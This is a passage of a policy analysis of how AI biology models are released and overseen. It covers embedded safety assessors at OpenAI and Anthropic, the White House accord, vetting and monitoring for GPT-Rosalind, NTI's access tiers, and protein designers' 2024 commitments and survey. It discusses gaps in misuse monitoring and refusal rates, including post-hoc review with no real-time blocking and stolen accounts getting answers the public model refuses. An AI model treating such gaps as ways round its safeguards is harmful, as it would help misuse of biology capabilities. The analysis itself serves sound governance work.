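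OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments cover alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring, and none is a review of biological misuse. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

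Apollo's terms with OpenAI are a useful model for anyone drafting an advisory board's rules. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

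*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a model that runs on the company's own servers. There may be no fix for an open-weights biology model, and EBRC advises considering separately how to disclose faults that developers can't easily repair.

Many safety researchers were disappointed, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper (both quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers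 worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the assessors themselves published support much of the criticism. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded, it seems rightly, that they fall short of what Altman promised.

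Wide access also brings more material than a few people can read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a person's.

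The table scores METR's arrangement at Anthropic, the strongest of the new ones, beside the two older boards.

| Feature | Google's council, 2019 | NSABB on H5N1, 2011–12 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Weak: broad ethical questions | Strong: whether to publish two named papers | Strong: risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Appointment | Weak: Google chose and dissolved it | Mixed: the government chose members, and the NIH ran the board | Weak: Anthropic chose METR |
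| Access | None promised | Strong: full papers, unpublished data and a classified briefing | Strong, with some exclusions |
| Timing | Dissolved before it could advise | Weak: the experiments were over | Strong: continuing access |
| Money | Unknown | Weak: the NIH had funded the research and some members | Strong on paper: Anthropic's criteria rule out equity and financial dependence |
| Publication and dissent | Weak: Google planned a summary | Strong: the minority's reasons are public | Strong: METR can publish and contest redactions |
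| Power over the decision | None | None: the health secretary decided | None announced |

### Auditors and directors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. A company monitors its own models, including for biological and chemical threats, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether these controls work as the company intends. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and must make sure the problems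 are fixed.

The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as designed, while an adviser can point out that the company shouldn't release a model even if those controls work. The directors on the committee have much more authority than either, since a company's board can normally overrule its executives, but they are responsible for the company's interests and may know little biology. A biosecurity board would probably gain influence by reporting to such a committee rather than to the team that wants to launch the model.

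The accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. Neither company's arrangements bind the other four companies. Google and Nvidia helped develop the biology tools AlphaFold and Evo 2, respectively, but many of the accord's concerns, such as models that hack into other systems, apply to general-purpose models. The accord may not cover specialised tools at all, and no university laboratory signed it.

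### Should a board be able to stop a release?

One argument for giving boards binding powers is that institutions often ignore inconvenient advice. The NSABB recommended early review of risky research for years, but got it only after a public dispute. During that dispute, the security expert John Steinbruner argued for mandatory biosecurity oversight to supplement or replace the board, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The case for binding powers is strongest for open weights, because a developer can't recall them after release.

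The usual objection to board review is that it is slow. About half a year passed between the arrival of the bird flu papers and the government's final decision, and AI developers often replace a model in less time than that. Such a delay would be tolerable for a few models with worrying functions but hard to justify for every enzyme predictor, so somebody would have to decide which tools go to the board.

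A binding decision can also be wrong. If the NSABB's advice of November 2011 had been binding, the journals would have had to follow a plan that depended on a data-sharing system nobody had built. The board changed its advice four months later. The six dissenters might answer that a binding decision would have been right about Fouchier's paper, and that is hard to disprove because the benefits and dangers of publishing it were both uncertain.

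A board that can block releases also takes on some responsibility for those it allows. If a tool it approved contributed to an outbreak, victims might try to sue its members, and the developer might cite the approval in its defence. Courts might reject both arguments, but members would still want insurance and would have a reason to block releases they had doubts about. Members of a board that only advises face less legal risk because the developer makes the final decision.

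A developer facing a veto would reasonably ask for detailed reasons and a chance to appeal, but those reasons could explain how the tool might do harm. EBRC warns that publishing even a precise definition of a dangerous capability can be hazardous. The NSABB dealt with this by meeting in closed session and hearing a classified briefing, which most university groups can't do. Closed meetings also prevent the public from judging whether a board is using its power well.

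There may not be enough independent experts either. SecureBio has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR has agreements with both. If such groups held vetoes, a few dozen people could block releases across much of the industry while relying on the same companies for access to models. Training more specialists would help only if someone other than the developers paid them.

A limited power would avoid much of this. For example, a board could have the right to delay the publication of weights by 60 days and to require the developer to respond to its advice publicly and in writing. The developer would still decide whether to publish and would keep most of the liability, and a mistaken objection would delay publication by two months. A developer could still wait out the delay and publish.

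University laboratories are unlikely to set up their own boards, and a shared board would have no power over them unless they agreed to it. The panel that EBRC proposed would only make recommendations, but a laboratory's funder could make them binding by writing them into the conditions of a grant before the team trains a model.

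## What do trusted-tester and managed-access programmes achieve?

A trusted-tester programme shows a developer how well a tool works in other people's laboratories, but scientists who try a tool for their own research are unlikely to discover how someone else might misuse it. Managed access keeps out people who can't show a scientific reason for wanting a tool, and it lets the developer see who has it. OpenAI's documents describe the rules for GPT-Rosalind, its biology model, in more detail than most developers give, but they don't include how many applicants it has refused or how much misuse it has found.

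### What testers can tell a developer

To gather user feedback, Google began offering research organisations early access to its AI co-scientist in February 2025. The assistant, built on Gemini, proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. The best-known result came from Imperial College London, where a team had spent years establishing a biological mechanism. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* repeats Google's account that the system took two days to return a top-ranked hypothesis matching that mechanism.

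The Imperial scientists already knew the answer, so they could recognise a correct hypothesis immediately. A laboratory that didn't know it would have had to test the hypothesis, and perhaps several wrong ones as well. This one case shows that the system can find a correct explanation, but not how often it does. Google would learn that from testers who use the system on open questions and report both failures and successes.

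All of this concerns usefulness, and the programme's purpose suggests that Google mainly asked about that. The Imperial result matters for misuse too, since a system that saves experts time might do the same for someone planning harm. But a microbiologist can't tell from ordinary work whether the system would help a person with much less training, or whether a determined person could get past its refusals. Developers need novice trials and red-teaming to find out. Google did examine the co-scientist's risks in some form, according to Epoch AI.

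Developers could still learn something about misuse from ordinary testers by asking whether the tool ever did anything the testers would not want a stranger to be able to do. A virologist might well notice such a capability but not think to mention it on a form about accuracy and speed. The answers would be incomplete, partly because testers may not report something worrying if it could lead the developer to restrict a tool they rely on.

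Google DeepMind has also shared AlphaProteo in phases, starting with selected testers. The model designs proteins that bind to a chosen target. This release was more cautious than that of AlphaFold 3, which anyone could use through a server on the first day. The difference is consistent with the company's safety case for AlphaFold 3, which relied partly on that model's inability to design new proteins.

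### How OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*. It offered the model as a research preview to qualified business customers in the United States, and said it was working with organisations including Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific. *Твърде опасен за хората?*, Vesti.bg's Bulgarian retelling of a Time report, says it was unclear why OpenAI had restricted this particular model. An OpenAI spokesperson said that working with trusted partners let the company give verified users more capable systems sooner while managing the risk.

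OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for the preview, required an organisation to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as improving public health or strengthening biodefence. The organisation needed a way to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. It also had to limit access to people with an approved need and remove their access promptly when that need ended. The person applying had to show government identification and provide basic information about the business.

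The public-benefit condition is probably the easiest to meet, because almost any biologist can describe a project that might improve health. An impostor would find it harder to fake a company with a compliance process, an accountable safety officer and business records that OpenAI can check. A legitimate start-up with six employees would also find these conditions hard to meet, although they are easy for Moderna.

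OpenAI also has a commercial interest in approving applicants. Its published prices for GPT-Rosalind took effect on 5 October 2026, so every approval since then can bring in revenue. The company lists McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain as partners that help customers find uses for the model. Banks and DNA suppliers face the same conflict when they check their own customers. This conflict is a reason to want evidence about the decisions OpenAI's reviewers make, though it doesn't mean that they are careless.

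OpenAI launched the biodefence programme next, on 29 May. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, it offered to pay for access for developers who build tools for early detection, epidemic modelling, screening and similar work. It also opened the model to selected US government bodies and allied partners with public-health or biodefence missions. Qualified developers in any country could apply, although the main programme had started with US customers only. In *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, Buntz (2026) reported that OpenAI had briefed the White House and several federal agencies on its approach.

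OpenAI reasons that advanced AI should give an advantage to the people who prevent and respond to biological threats. This is a good use of managed access, because an open release would give attackers the same help at the same time. However, the work that partners described in May was mostly planned or at an early stage. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was examining how AI could help it design and test medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to add the model to a system for screening enzymes. CEPI, which funds epidemic vaccines, planned to use the model to speed up vaccine development, including for an Ebola outbreak then under way.

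On 11 September, OpenAI ended the preview and made GPT-Rosalind available to eligible organisations worldwide. Some foreign companies had probably gained access earlier, since Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI was opening global access and that the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk had joined.

On 15 October, OpenAI announced the Rosalind Academic Plan, a separate access route for university laboratories, in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. A Russian news report, *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026), says that approved laboratories get up to 30 free seats for up to 12 months. Only laboratories at US universities can apply, so a university group elsewhere has to use the route for business customers.

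### Vetting in place of refusals

OpenAI relies much more on vetting for GPT-Rosalind than for its public models. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) says OpenAI trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and calls trusted access the "primary safeguard". The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology, the same level as ChatGPT agent, and the company's Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards.

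OpenAI looks for misuse of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 after the model has answered, using automatic classifiers, patterns in an account's activity, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. It also checks whether the work still matches the purpose it approved, and can narrow or withdraw access. No automatic monitor blocks a dangerous answer as the model produces it, so a harmful answer could reach a user before anyone had looked at it. This arrangement relies on OpenAI's estimate that causing severe harm would take weeks or months, even more than ChatGPT agent's safeguards did.

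Trusted access means fewer pointless refusals for scientists. Many chatbots refuse some questions about viruses no matter who asks. James Diggans, who is responsible for policy and biosecurity at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, called this frustrating but thought it was the right decision, Vesti.bg reports. Trusted access lets a company set different refusal rules for a vaccine laboratory and an anonymous user.

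According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the newest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, has the same weights as OpenAI's main model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-6 Astra declined 29.2% of questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 declined 9.4%. The previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, declined 1.8%, so the new version is stricter, at least on this test.

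On the same test, GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%, with refusals counted as wrong. Since the two models share their weights, most of that gap presumably comes from questions that Astra declined. Approved customers therefore get abilities that the public model already has, and the vetting determines who may use them.

OpenAI also divides its customers into two groups, according to its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery customers use the 5.5 model for everyday work such as reviewing literature and analysing data, with extra safeguards and stricter monitoring. Research customers do more advanced biology and can use the newest model after a further review. This division makes sense because many biologists mainly need help with analysis and never ask questions a cautious model would refuse. Customers need separate approval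 to use the API and may not build the model into products for outsiders.

A separate scheme covers biologists who want to use OpenAI's main models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out its terms. Customers must use the models only for the work they described, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. They tick boxes to confirm that they have controls against insider threats, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate. OpenAI can ask for more documents or suspend a customer at its own discretion, and most customers must cover its costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. These terms give organisations a strong reason to watch their own staff, but OpenAI still relies on what customers say about themselves unless it decides to check.

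### What OpenAI has not reported

OpenAI's launch announcement, its system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and its help page don't give the number of applications, approvals, refusals or customers suspended for misuse. The refusal percentages for GPT-Rosalind-6 are about test questions, not applicants. Without figures on applications and approvals, outsiders can't tell whether the programme turns away half its applicants or approves nearly everyone who fills in the form correctly.

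Even a report of no detected misuse would be hard to interpret. It might mean that the vetting worked, that nobody dangerous applied, or that the monitoring missed misuse. Figures on refusals would be more informative if OpenAI grouped the reasons into broad categories, such as a false identity, weak security or an unsuitable project, which it could publish without helping an attacker. Breaking refusals down by country and type of institution would also show whom the rules burden most.

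OpenAI set up the programme voluntarily and makes every decision itself. In the report that Vesti.bg retells, Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared this kind of arrangement to letting companies decide how much pollution may go into drinking water. Mark DeSaulnier, a Democratic congressman from California, thought the federal government had a role. Their objection is to who decides, so it would remain even if OpenAI's reviewers always chose well.

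### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's four levels

OpenAI designed its programme for one family of models on its own servers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wanted rules that any developer of a biology tool could use, including university groups that plan to make their models downloadable. Its January 2026 framework has four risk levels. At each of the upper three, the rule for downloading the full model is stricter than the rule for using it through an API.

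| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of protein or DNA sequences, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to avoid existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
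| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason |

The API column is one level less strict than the download column. NTI allows this because a host can monitor an API, whereas someone with the full model can remove its safeguards. Monitoring can be fairly simple, such as counting each user's requests and reviewing anyone who sends an unusual number. Hosts can also flag requests that don't fit the tool's normal use. The lighter rule is only justified if the host actually monitors use, and NTI acknowledges that many oversight methods need more development.

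A developer must first decide a tool's level. NTI describes general misuse scenarios for eight types of tool and asks developers to consider how much their own tool could contribute to these. It also lists features that may justify a higher level: training on new experimental data, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and predictions that hold across many kinds of organism. NTI says the assessment should ideally involve biosecurity experts, but accepts that many developers have no access to them. A developer who grades a tool alone has an incentive to choose the lower of two plausible levels.

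Existing tools don't fit the table very well. AlphaFold 3 seems close to NTI's example for level 1, tools that anyone could download, but Google DeepMind limited the weights to academics. Evo 2 looks more like the example for level 2. Its developers left many viruses out of the training data, but scientists have since used it to make working bacteriophages. If Evo 2 belongs in level 2, the Arc Institute should have checked who was downloading the weights, but it released them to everyone. On this reading, the safer tool had the tighter restrictions, as one would expect if commercial interests and scientific custom have mattered more than risk in deciding access.

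NTI based its user checks on the customer screening that synthetic DNA companies already do, often called "know your customer". At the lowest level, a host confirms the user's email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. At the next level, it verifies the user's identity more firmly and looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community. For a level 4 download, it also examines the project, for instance by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows about the work.

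DNA synthesis companies go further than NTI's rules with their riskiest orders, and often ask for a signature from the customer's biosafety officer. NTI's lighter rules are reasonable, because a DNA company ships physical material while a software tool only produces information. NTI says a tool that also controls laboratory robots may need additional oversight.

### One researcher, two requests

Suppose a scientist works at a small gene-therapy institute that opened three years ago and is little known abroad. The scientist wants to use a level 3 tool like the one in NTI's example to design a virus shell that can deliver a gene to patients who are already immune to the usual shells.

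The scientist first applies to use the tool through an API. The host automatically checks that the email address belongs to the institute. Nobody at the host recognises the name, so an employee looks at the institute's website and finds that it works on gene therapy. Membership of a relevant scientific group or a sensible explanation of the affiliation would also help. The host approves the request without needing to know about the project. It can then monitor the account and ask questions if, for example, the scientist starts sending sequences from a dangerous pathogen unrelated to gene therapy.

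Some months later, the scientist asks to download the full model to train it further on the institute's unpublished results. The host might first suggest doing this through the API, which some hosts allow. If the scientist still needs a copy, the host must be more certain of their identity, so it arranges a video call or checks a government identity document. It also looks for publications, conference talks or an ORCID record, a public profile that links researchers to their work. An early-career scientist may have little of this, and NTI lets the host accept a reasonable explanation instead. The host also needs a reason for the download, and may require a short course on preventing misuse if one exists.

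Finally, the scientist signs a licence that forbids passing the model on. NTI suggests a real signature, since people tend to click through online terms without reading them. Once the scientist has the model, the host can't see how it is used, so the host has to judge correctly beforehand whether to grant access.

A host with doubts can refuse the download and leave the API access in place. The scientist can then continue most of the work while the host keeps monitoring it. Without an API, the host would have to either hand over the full model or turn the scientist away, and would probably turn away people from unfamiliar institutes more often.

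Different hosts might reach different decisions on the same evidence. NTI's checks aren't compulsory, and NTI says the decisions depend on the good-faith judgement of whoever makes them. An applicant refused by one host could also try another with a similar tool. Shared platforms that host many tools would make decisions more consistent, which is one reason NTI recommends that funders pay for them.

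### What managed access costs, and whom it excludes

NTI based the framework partly on interviews with six organisations that had used or considered managed access. It then interviewed 15 more people and held an online workshop in September 2025. The six organisations, which NTI doesn't name in its case studies, include two projects at US national laboratories, a vaccine collaboration, a funder of health research and two small organisations.

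The small organisations had the most trouble paying for managed access. They mentioned the cost of cloud computing, lawyers for licence agreements and staff time for checking users. One of them, a foundation that shares datasets for training AI models, spent considerable time and legal fees on licensing because its data contributors wanted different terms. The national laboratories already had the computers, lawyers and procedures they needed. Most biology models come from universities, which are usually more like the foundation than the laboratories. At a university, even a simple registration page can lapse when the student who runs it graduates.

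In many of the cases, people judged the risk ad hoc, with little guidance. One national laboratory organised its own consultation with biosecurity experts because it knew of no established method. The vaccine collaboration had to weigh accidents, deliberate misuse, data security and large-scale experiments together without a systematic method. Another national laboratory had built a detailed model of how epidemics spread in the United States, and its government sponsor told it to restrict access. Staff thought the decision would have been much harder without that instruction.

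That laboratory also has the tightest access control of the six because it never gives the model to anyone. Federal agencies describe a scenario, and the laboratory runs the model and briefs them on the results. This prevents copying and ensures that someone with expertise explains the output. But the computing required limits how often anyone can use the model, and few journals will publish results from a model that readers can't inspect. Several of the organisations had negotiated with publishers over what they could hold back. A university group with the same concerns may have to choose between restricting a tool and publishing a paper that its students need.

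The foundation restricted access mainly to let contributors publish their own data first, rather than for safety. It already knew most of its users, so it had not needed formal checks. Its experience therefore provides little evidence of how well a small organisation could vet strangers.

NTI's interviewees worried a great deal about fairness. Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at established, wealthy institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An automatic check may flag an unfamiliar email address as suspicious, so one interviewee wanted a person to review applications. Others said that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and that some researchers are afraid to identify themselves because their work could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. CEPI has committed to fair access for its own AI tools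 and has consulted people on what that should mean.

OpenAI's rules raise the same concern. A small institute abroad can apply for GPT-Rosalind, but it has to meet security and governance conditions that suit large companies, and it can't use the free academic plan. OpenAI could reduce the problem by extending that plan to universities in other countries and helping those that lack the required controls.

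Managed access can also bring in people whom open release leaves out. Running a large model takes computing power and technical skill, and many laboratories have neither. A well-designed API provides both, and several interviewees cited Galaxy, a free platform for biological data analysis, as an example. An API with light checks may be more useful to a hospital laboratory with one old server than model weights it can't run. It is less useful than the weights to a computational group that wants to study how the model works.

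### A third party as gatekeeper

In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues published a study in *Science* showing that DNA companies' screening did not always catch sequences that AI tools had altered. The team judged that some of its data and software could help people get around that screening, so Microsoft announced tiered access to them with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a small organisation in Geneva. Working with IBBIS meant that Microsoft did not run the access checks alone.

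One of NTI's case studies, of an organisation it doesn't name, closely matches this scheme. When NTI interviewed the organisation's staff, they were planning to check each applicant's identity, connection with the life sciences and reason for wanting the materials. What an applicant could see would depend on these checks, and the agreement they had to sign would depend on which materials they wanted. The staff expected to spend time on every application and to need legal advice on matters such as export controls.

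A specialist body is well placed to control access because it knows the field better than most developers do and doesn't earn more by approving more customers. Other scientists can still check a published result, which they couldn't do if the authors kept the data to themselves. This arrangement would suit a university laboratory with a single worrying model and nobody to review applications, but it may be hard to extend to hundreds of tools unless someone pays for the staff.

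### Approved insiders and copied models

Initial checks cannot stop an approved user who later decides to cause harm, or one who always meant to but has a good record, because the person's identity is real and the project may be too. Anthropic's decision to block scientists over possible weapons work suggests that a scientific career is weak evidence of good intentions.

To limit misuse by people it has approved, a developer has to rely on controls that apply after approval. OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind customers to control insider risks and compares what they do with the purpose it approved. That comparison should work best when someone's requests move far from their stated project, but it will often fail when a vaccine researcher misuses the tool for something that looks like vaccine research. OpenAI also requires each customer to name a responsible person, which is useful because an employer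 may notice a change in behaviour that OpenAI can't see from the requests.

Organisations also have passwords stolen, and a thief who gets into an approved GPT-Rosalind account can get answers that the public model would refuse. OpenAI can close the account once someone notices the break-in.

Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can't revoke their access, and one approved person can give copies to thousands of others. A licence lets the developer sue that person, which may deter a university or a company but won't bring the model back. For tools at its upper two levels, NTI therefore also suggests letting approved scientists work with the weights on a protected system that prevents them from exporting the model. This costs more to run than a download page, but the developer can still end someone's access.

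## Do the scientists and publics consulted accept the result?

The roughly 50 protein designers who answered a 2024 survey were divided over whether developers should ever restrict AI biology tools for safety reasons, and most doubted the reasons developers had given so far. A survey this small is weak evidence about biologists in general. There is even less evidence about the public, because developers have rarely consulted them.

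Three groups have a stake in release decisions: the scientists who build the tools, the larger number who use them, and the public, who might suffer from an attack or wait longer for a vaccine because a restriction slowed the research. Builders have had the most influence, since they make the decisions and help write the field's principles. Users have given feedback as testers or, with AlphaFold 3, protested in an open letter after the launch. The public has rarely taken part directly, though officials and health organisations have sometimes represented it.

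### What protein designers promised in 2024

The main statement by builders came out of a summit on AI safety that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held on 25 October 2023. Academics and people from companies, philanthropies and government attended. Ten people then wrote *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design* (Carter, Curtis, Emerson and colleagues, 2024), dated 8 March 2024. The ten included protein designers, an ethicist, and staff of the vaccine funder CEPI and the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio.

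A week after the commitment was launched, 154 scientists from 28 countries had signed it, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). Only 32 more signed in the following 13 months, bringing the total to 186 by 24 April 2025. GeekWire reported that Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories, and a spokesperson pointed instead to the company's own principles and its consultation on AlphaFold. Two of its researchers had signed by April 2025.

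The signatories don't represent the field evenly. The United States and China together produce most of the biology models that Epoch AI catalogued, but only six signatories named an institution in China. None named one in Africa, although five people based there are on a separate list of supporters from outside the developer community. In *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, the Institute for Protein Design invites senior researchers to sign, which leaves out many of the students who write a laboratory's code. A signature also doesn't mean that the person's institution endorses the statement, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*.

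In the fifth of ten commitments, signatories promise to "continuously evaluate the capabilities of our protein design software" and to look for and reduce all meaningful risks. The statement suggests ways to do this, such as evaluating a system and resolving any meaningful risk before release, and limiting the release if a risk can't be resolved, but each signatory may choose what is appropriate. The introductory principles are firmer and describe a duty to assess risks before sharing a tool widely. Under these principles, scientific experts with relevant knowledge should make the assessment and consider what the release adds to existing risks, but they don't have to come from outside the team.

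Signatories therefore agreed to assess their tools, but not to use a particular test, adopt a definition of "meaningful" or prove that they had done the assessment. *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the commitments "long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions". That seems fair, although laboratories could immediately act on the promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

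### Have the signatories kept their promises?

Nobody seems to have published an audit of the signatories. The models that Epoch AI catalogued all appeared at least six months after the statement, and few of their developers documented a risk assessment, which suggests that the commitments have not changed the field's habits much. But Epoch AI did not report separate figures for signatories' models, and a team can evaluate a model without writing about it. A signatory who did not write about an evaluation would still fall short of the ninth commitment, which is to communicate the benefits and risks of their research.

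*Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) lists four developers that had tried to assess or reduce the risks of a biology model: Google DeepMind with AlphaFold 3, EvolutionaryScale with ESM3, the Arc Institute with the first Evo, and the University of Wisconsin-Madison with Protein Set Transformer. Members of Rosetta Commons, a network of more than 100 protein-modelling laboratories, wrote the response after the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on the safety of chemical and biological AI models. After training Evo, Arc's researchers asked specialists in fields such as epidemiology about misuse, unequal effects on health and environmental damage. The Wisconsin team had independent experts consider its virus model before releasing the code and weights.

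Scientists from Arc and EvolutionaryScale signed the statement, so those two cases are consistent with it. But Arc's work on Evo was probably well under way before anyone signed, so it is poor evidence that the statement changed anything. Curtis and colleagues knew of no developer that had assessed a biology model before training it, or had decided beforehand what result would require a safeguard. They asked scientists about biosecurity evaluations of their own work, and some described checking individual proteins for toxicity or allergic reactions, but none described assessing a model.

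Signatories also promised to review risks at regular, secure meetings. Rosetta Commons held a biosecurity roundtable in August 2024 and took part in a public event and a workshop in January 2025, as described in its *Biodesign in Focus* (2025). The workshop led to *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, which recommends actions for scientists, policy staff and funders. These meetings show that some people kept working on the commitments, but they don't show whether laboratories carried them out.

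The tenth commitment is to revise the text "as needed", with no set date. An opinion article in Undark (2026) argues that a declaration on AI in biology should have version numbers, a published schedule for review and amendments made openly by the community. Regular reviews would also give signatories an occasion to report what they had done.

### The Rosetta Commons survey

Curtis and colleagues ran a survey for their reply to NIST. In mid-November 2024, they invited the audience at European RosettaCon, a conference in Denmark, to answer it through a QR code on the auditorium screen. They later posted it in a Slack workspace open to all Rosetta Commons members. About three-quarters of the responses came in during the conference, which is why most respondents were in Europe.

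The survey took about two minutes, and people could answer anonymously and skip questions. In the introduction, they read that their answers might support a comment to NIST. It included a United Nations definition of biosecurity that covers food safety and the health of people, animals and plants. It also noted that computational biologists usually use the word to mean the ways their data and tools could help or harm, deliberately or by accident. After the first question on biosecurity, the survey used the phrase "safety and security" instead.

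| What the survey asked about | Answers | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Where respondents were | 48 | Mostly Europe |
| Familiarity with biosecurity | 54 | A majority were at least moderately familiar with it |
| Concern about the safety or security implications of published research | 53 | About half had come across at least one article that concerned them |
| Confidence in evaluating the safety and security implications of their own research | 54 | A majority felt confident |
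| Knowing whom to talk to about concerns over their own research | 54 | Charted but not discussed |
| Whether it is sometimes justified to limit access to protein design tools or methods over safety or security concerns | 54 | Opinions were spread broadly across the options |
| Whether the justifications given for past limits have been credible | 51 | Most did not find them credible |

The last two results are compatible, because a scientist may think some future tool should stay restricted and still disbelieve what a company said about an earlier one. About half the respondents had read something that worried them, so they were not indifferent to danger. They seem to have distrusted the people who invoked safety more than they doubted that a tool could be unsafe.

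These results don't show what share of biologists agree, because the 51 respondents were not a random sample. They were at one conference or active in one network, noticed the invitation and chose to respond. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Curtis and colleagues don't say how many people saw the invitation, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

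Rosetta Commons is also an unusual community, because its members share software with one another and restrictions on other groups' models directly limit their work. Some respondents were probably thinking of the dispute over AlphaFold 3, which was only six months old. Respondents also knew that a government institute might read their answers, which gave anyone who feared new rules a reason to object. A survey of virologists, hospital scientists or biosecurity officials might have given very different results.

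Curtis and colleagues add that the respondents may mainly have been users of the tools. The survey therefore does not reliably measure what builders think, and it does not cover the views of people outside science. But it is good evidence of distrust among scientists whose cooperation developers and governments need. If those scientists think a safety rule is dishonest, they are more likely to work on rebuilding a restricted model than on protecting it.

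### Which restrictions do scientists object to?

In the rest of their reply, Curtis and colleagues accept that some safeguards may be necessary but criticise several common proposals, including regulating models by the computing power used to train them. Participants in the August 2024 roundtable broadly agreed that computing power is a poor measure of danger. GEMME, one of the most effective models for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, trains in minutes on an ordinary laptop, so a limit based on computing power would miss it.

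They also object to making biology models refuse requests the way chatbots do. A chatbot can sometimes detect bad intent in the wording of a question, but an amino acid sequence doesn't show what the user wants it for. A structure predictor that withholds some structures is also failing at its job. This is a good argument against inferring intent from a sequence, but a weaker one against blocking particular sequences for every user, as AlphaFold Server did.

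Curtis and colleagues object to access controls mainly for practical reasons. A small university group may be unable to run such controls indefinitely, and if the rules required it to, the model might become unavailable to everyone. They want any group that has to check its users to get outside support, and other scientists to remain free to develop the model further. They also want researchers to test a safeguard before anyone recommends it widely.

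They propose instead that advisory bodies or consultation services help scientists think about misuse while planning a project, before a model exists. Funders could favour applicants who used them. The US advisory board on biosecurity drew a similar conclusion from the bird flu dispute. The proposal suggests that scientists who reject restrictions at release may accept advice that comes early enough to shape the work.

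### Is safety a pretext for commercial secrecy?

Some scientists told Curtis and colleagues that companies could use biosecurity as a pretext for delaying or withholding a model they want to profit from. Both of their examples involve Google DeepMind. Some doubted that safety was the only reason the company withheld the weights of AlphaMissense. After the open letter about AlphaFold 3, the company promised to release that model's weights, which made people question why it had withheld them at all.

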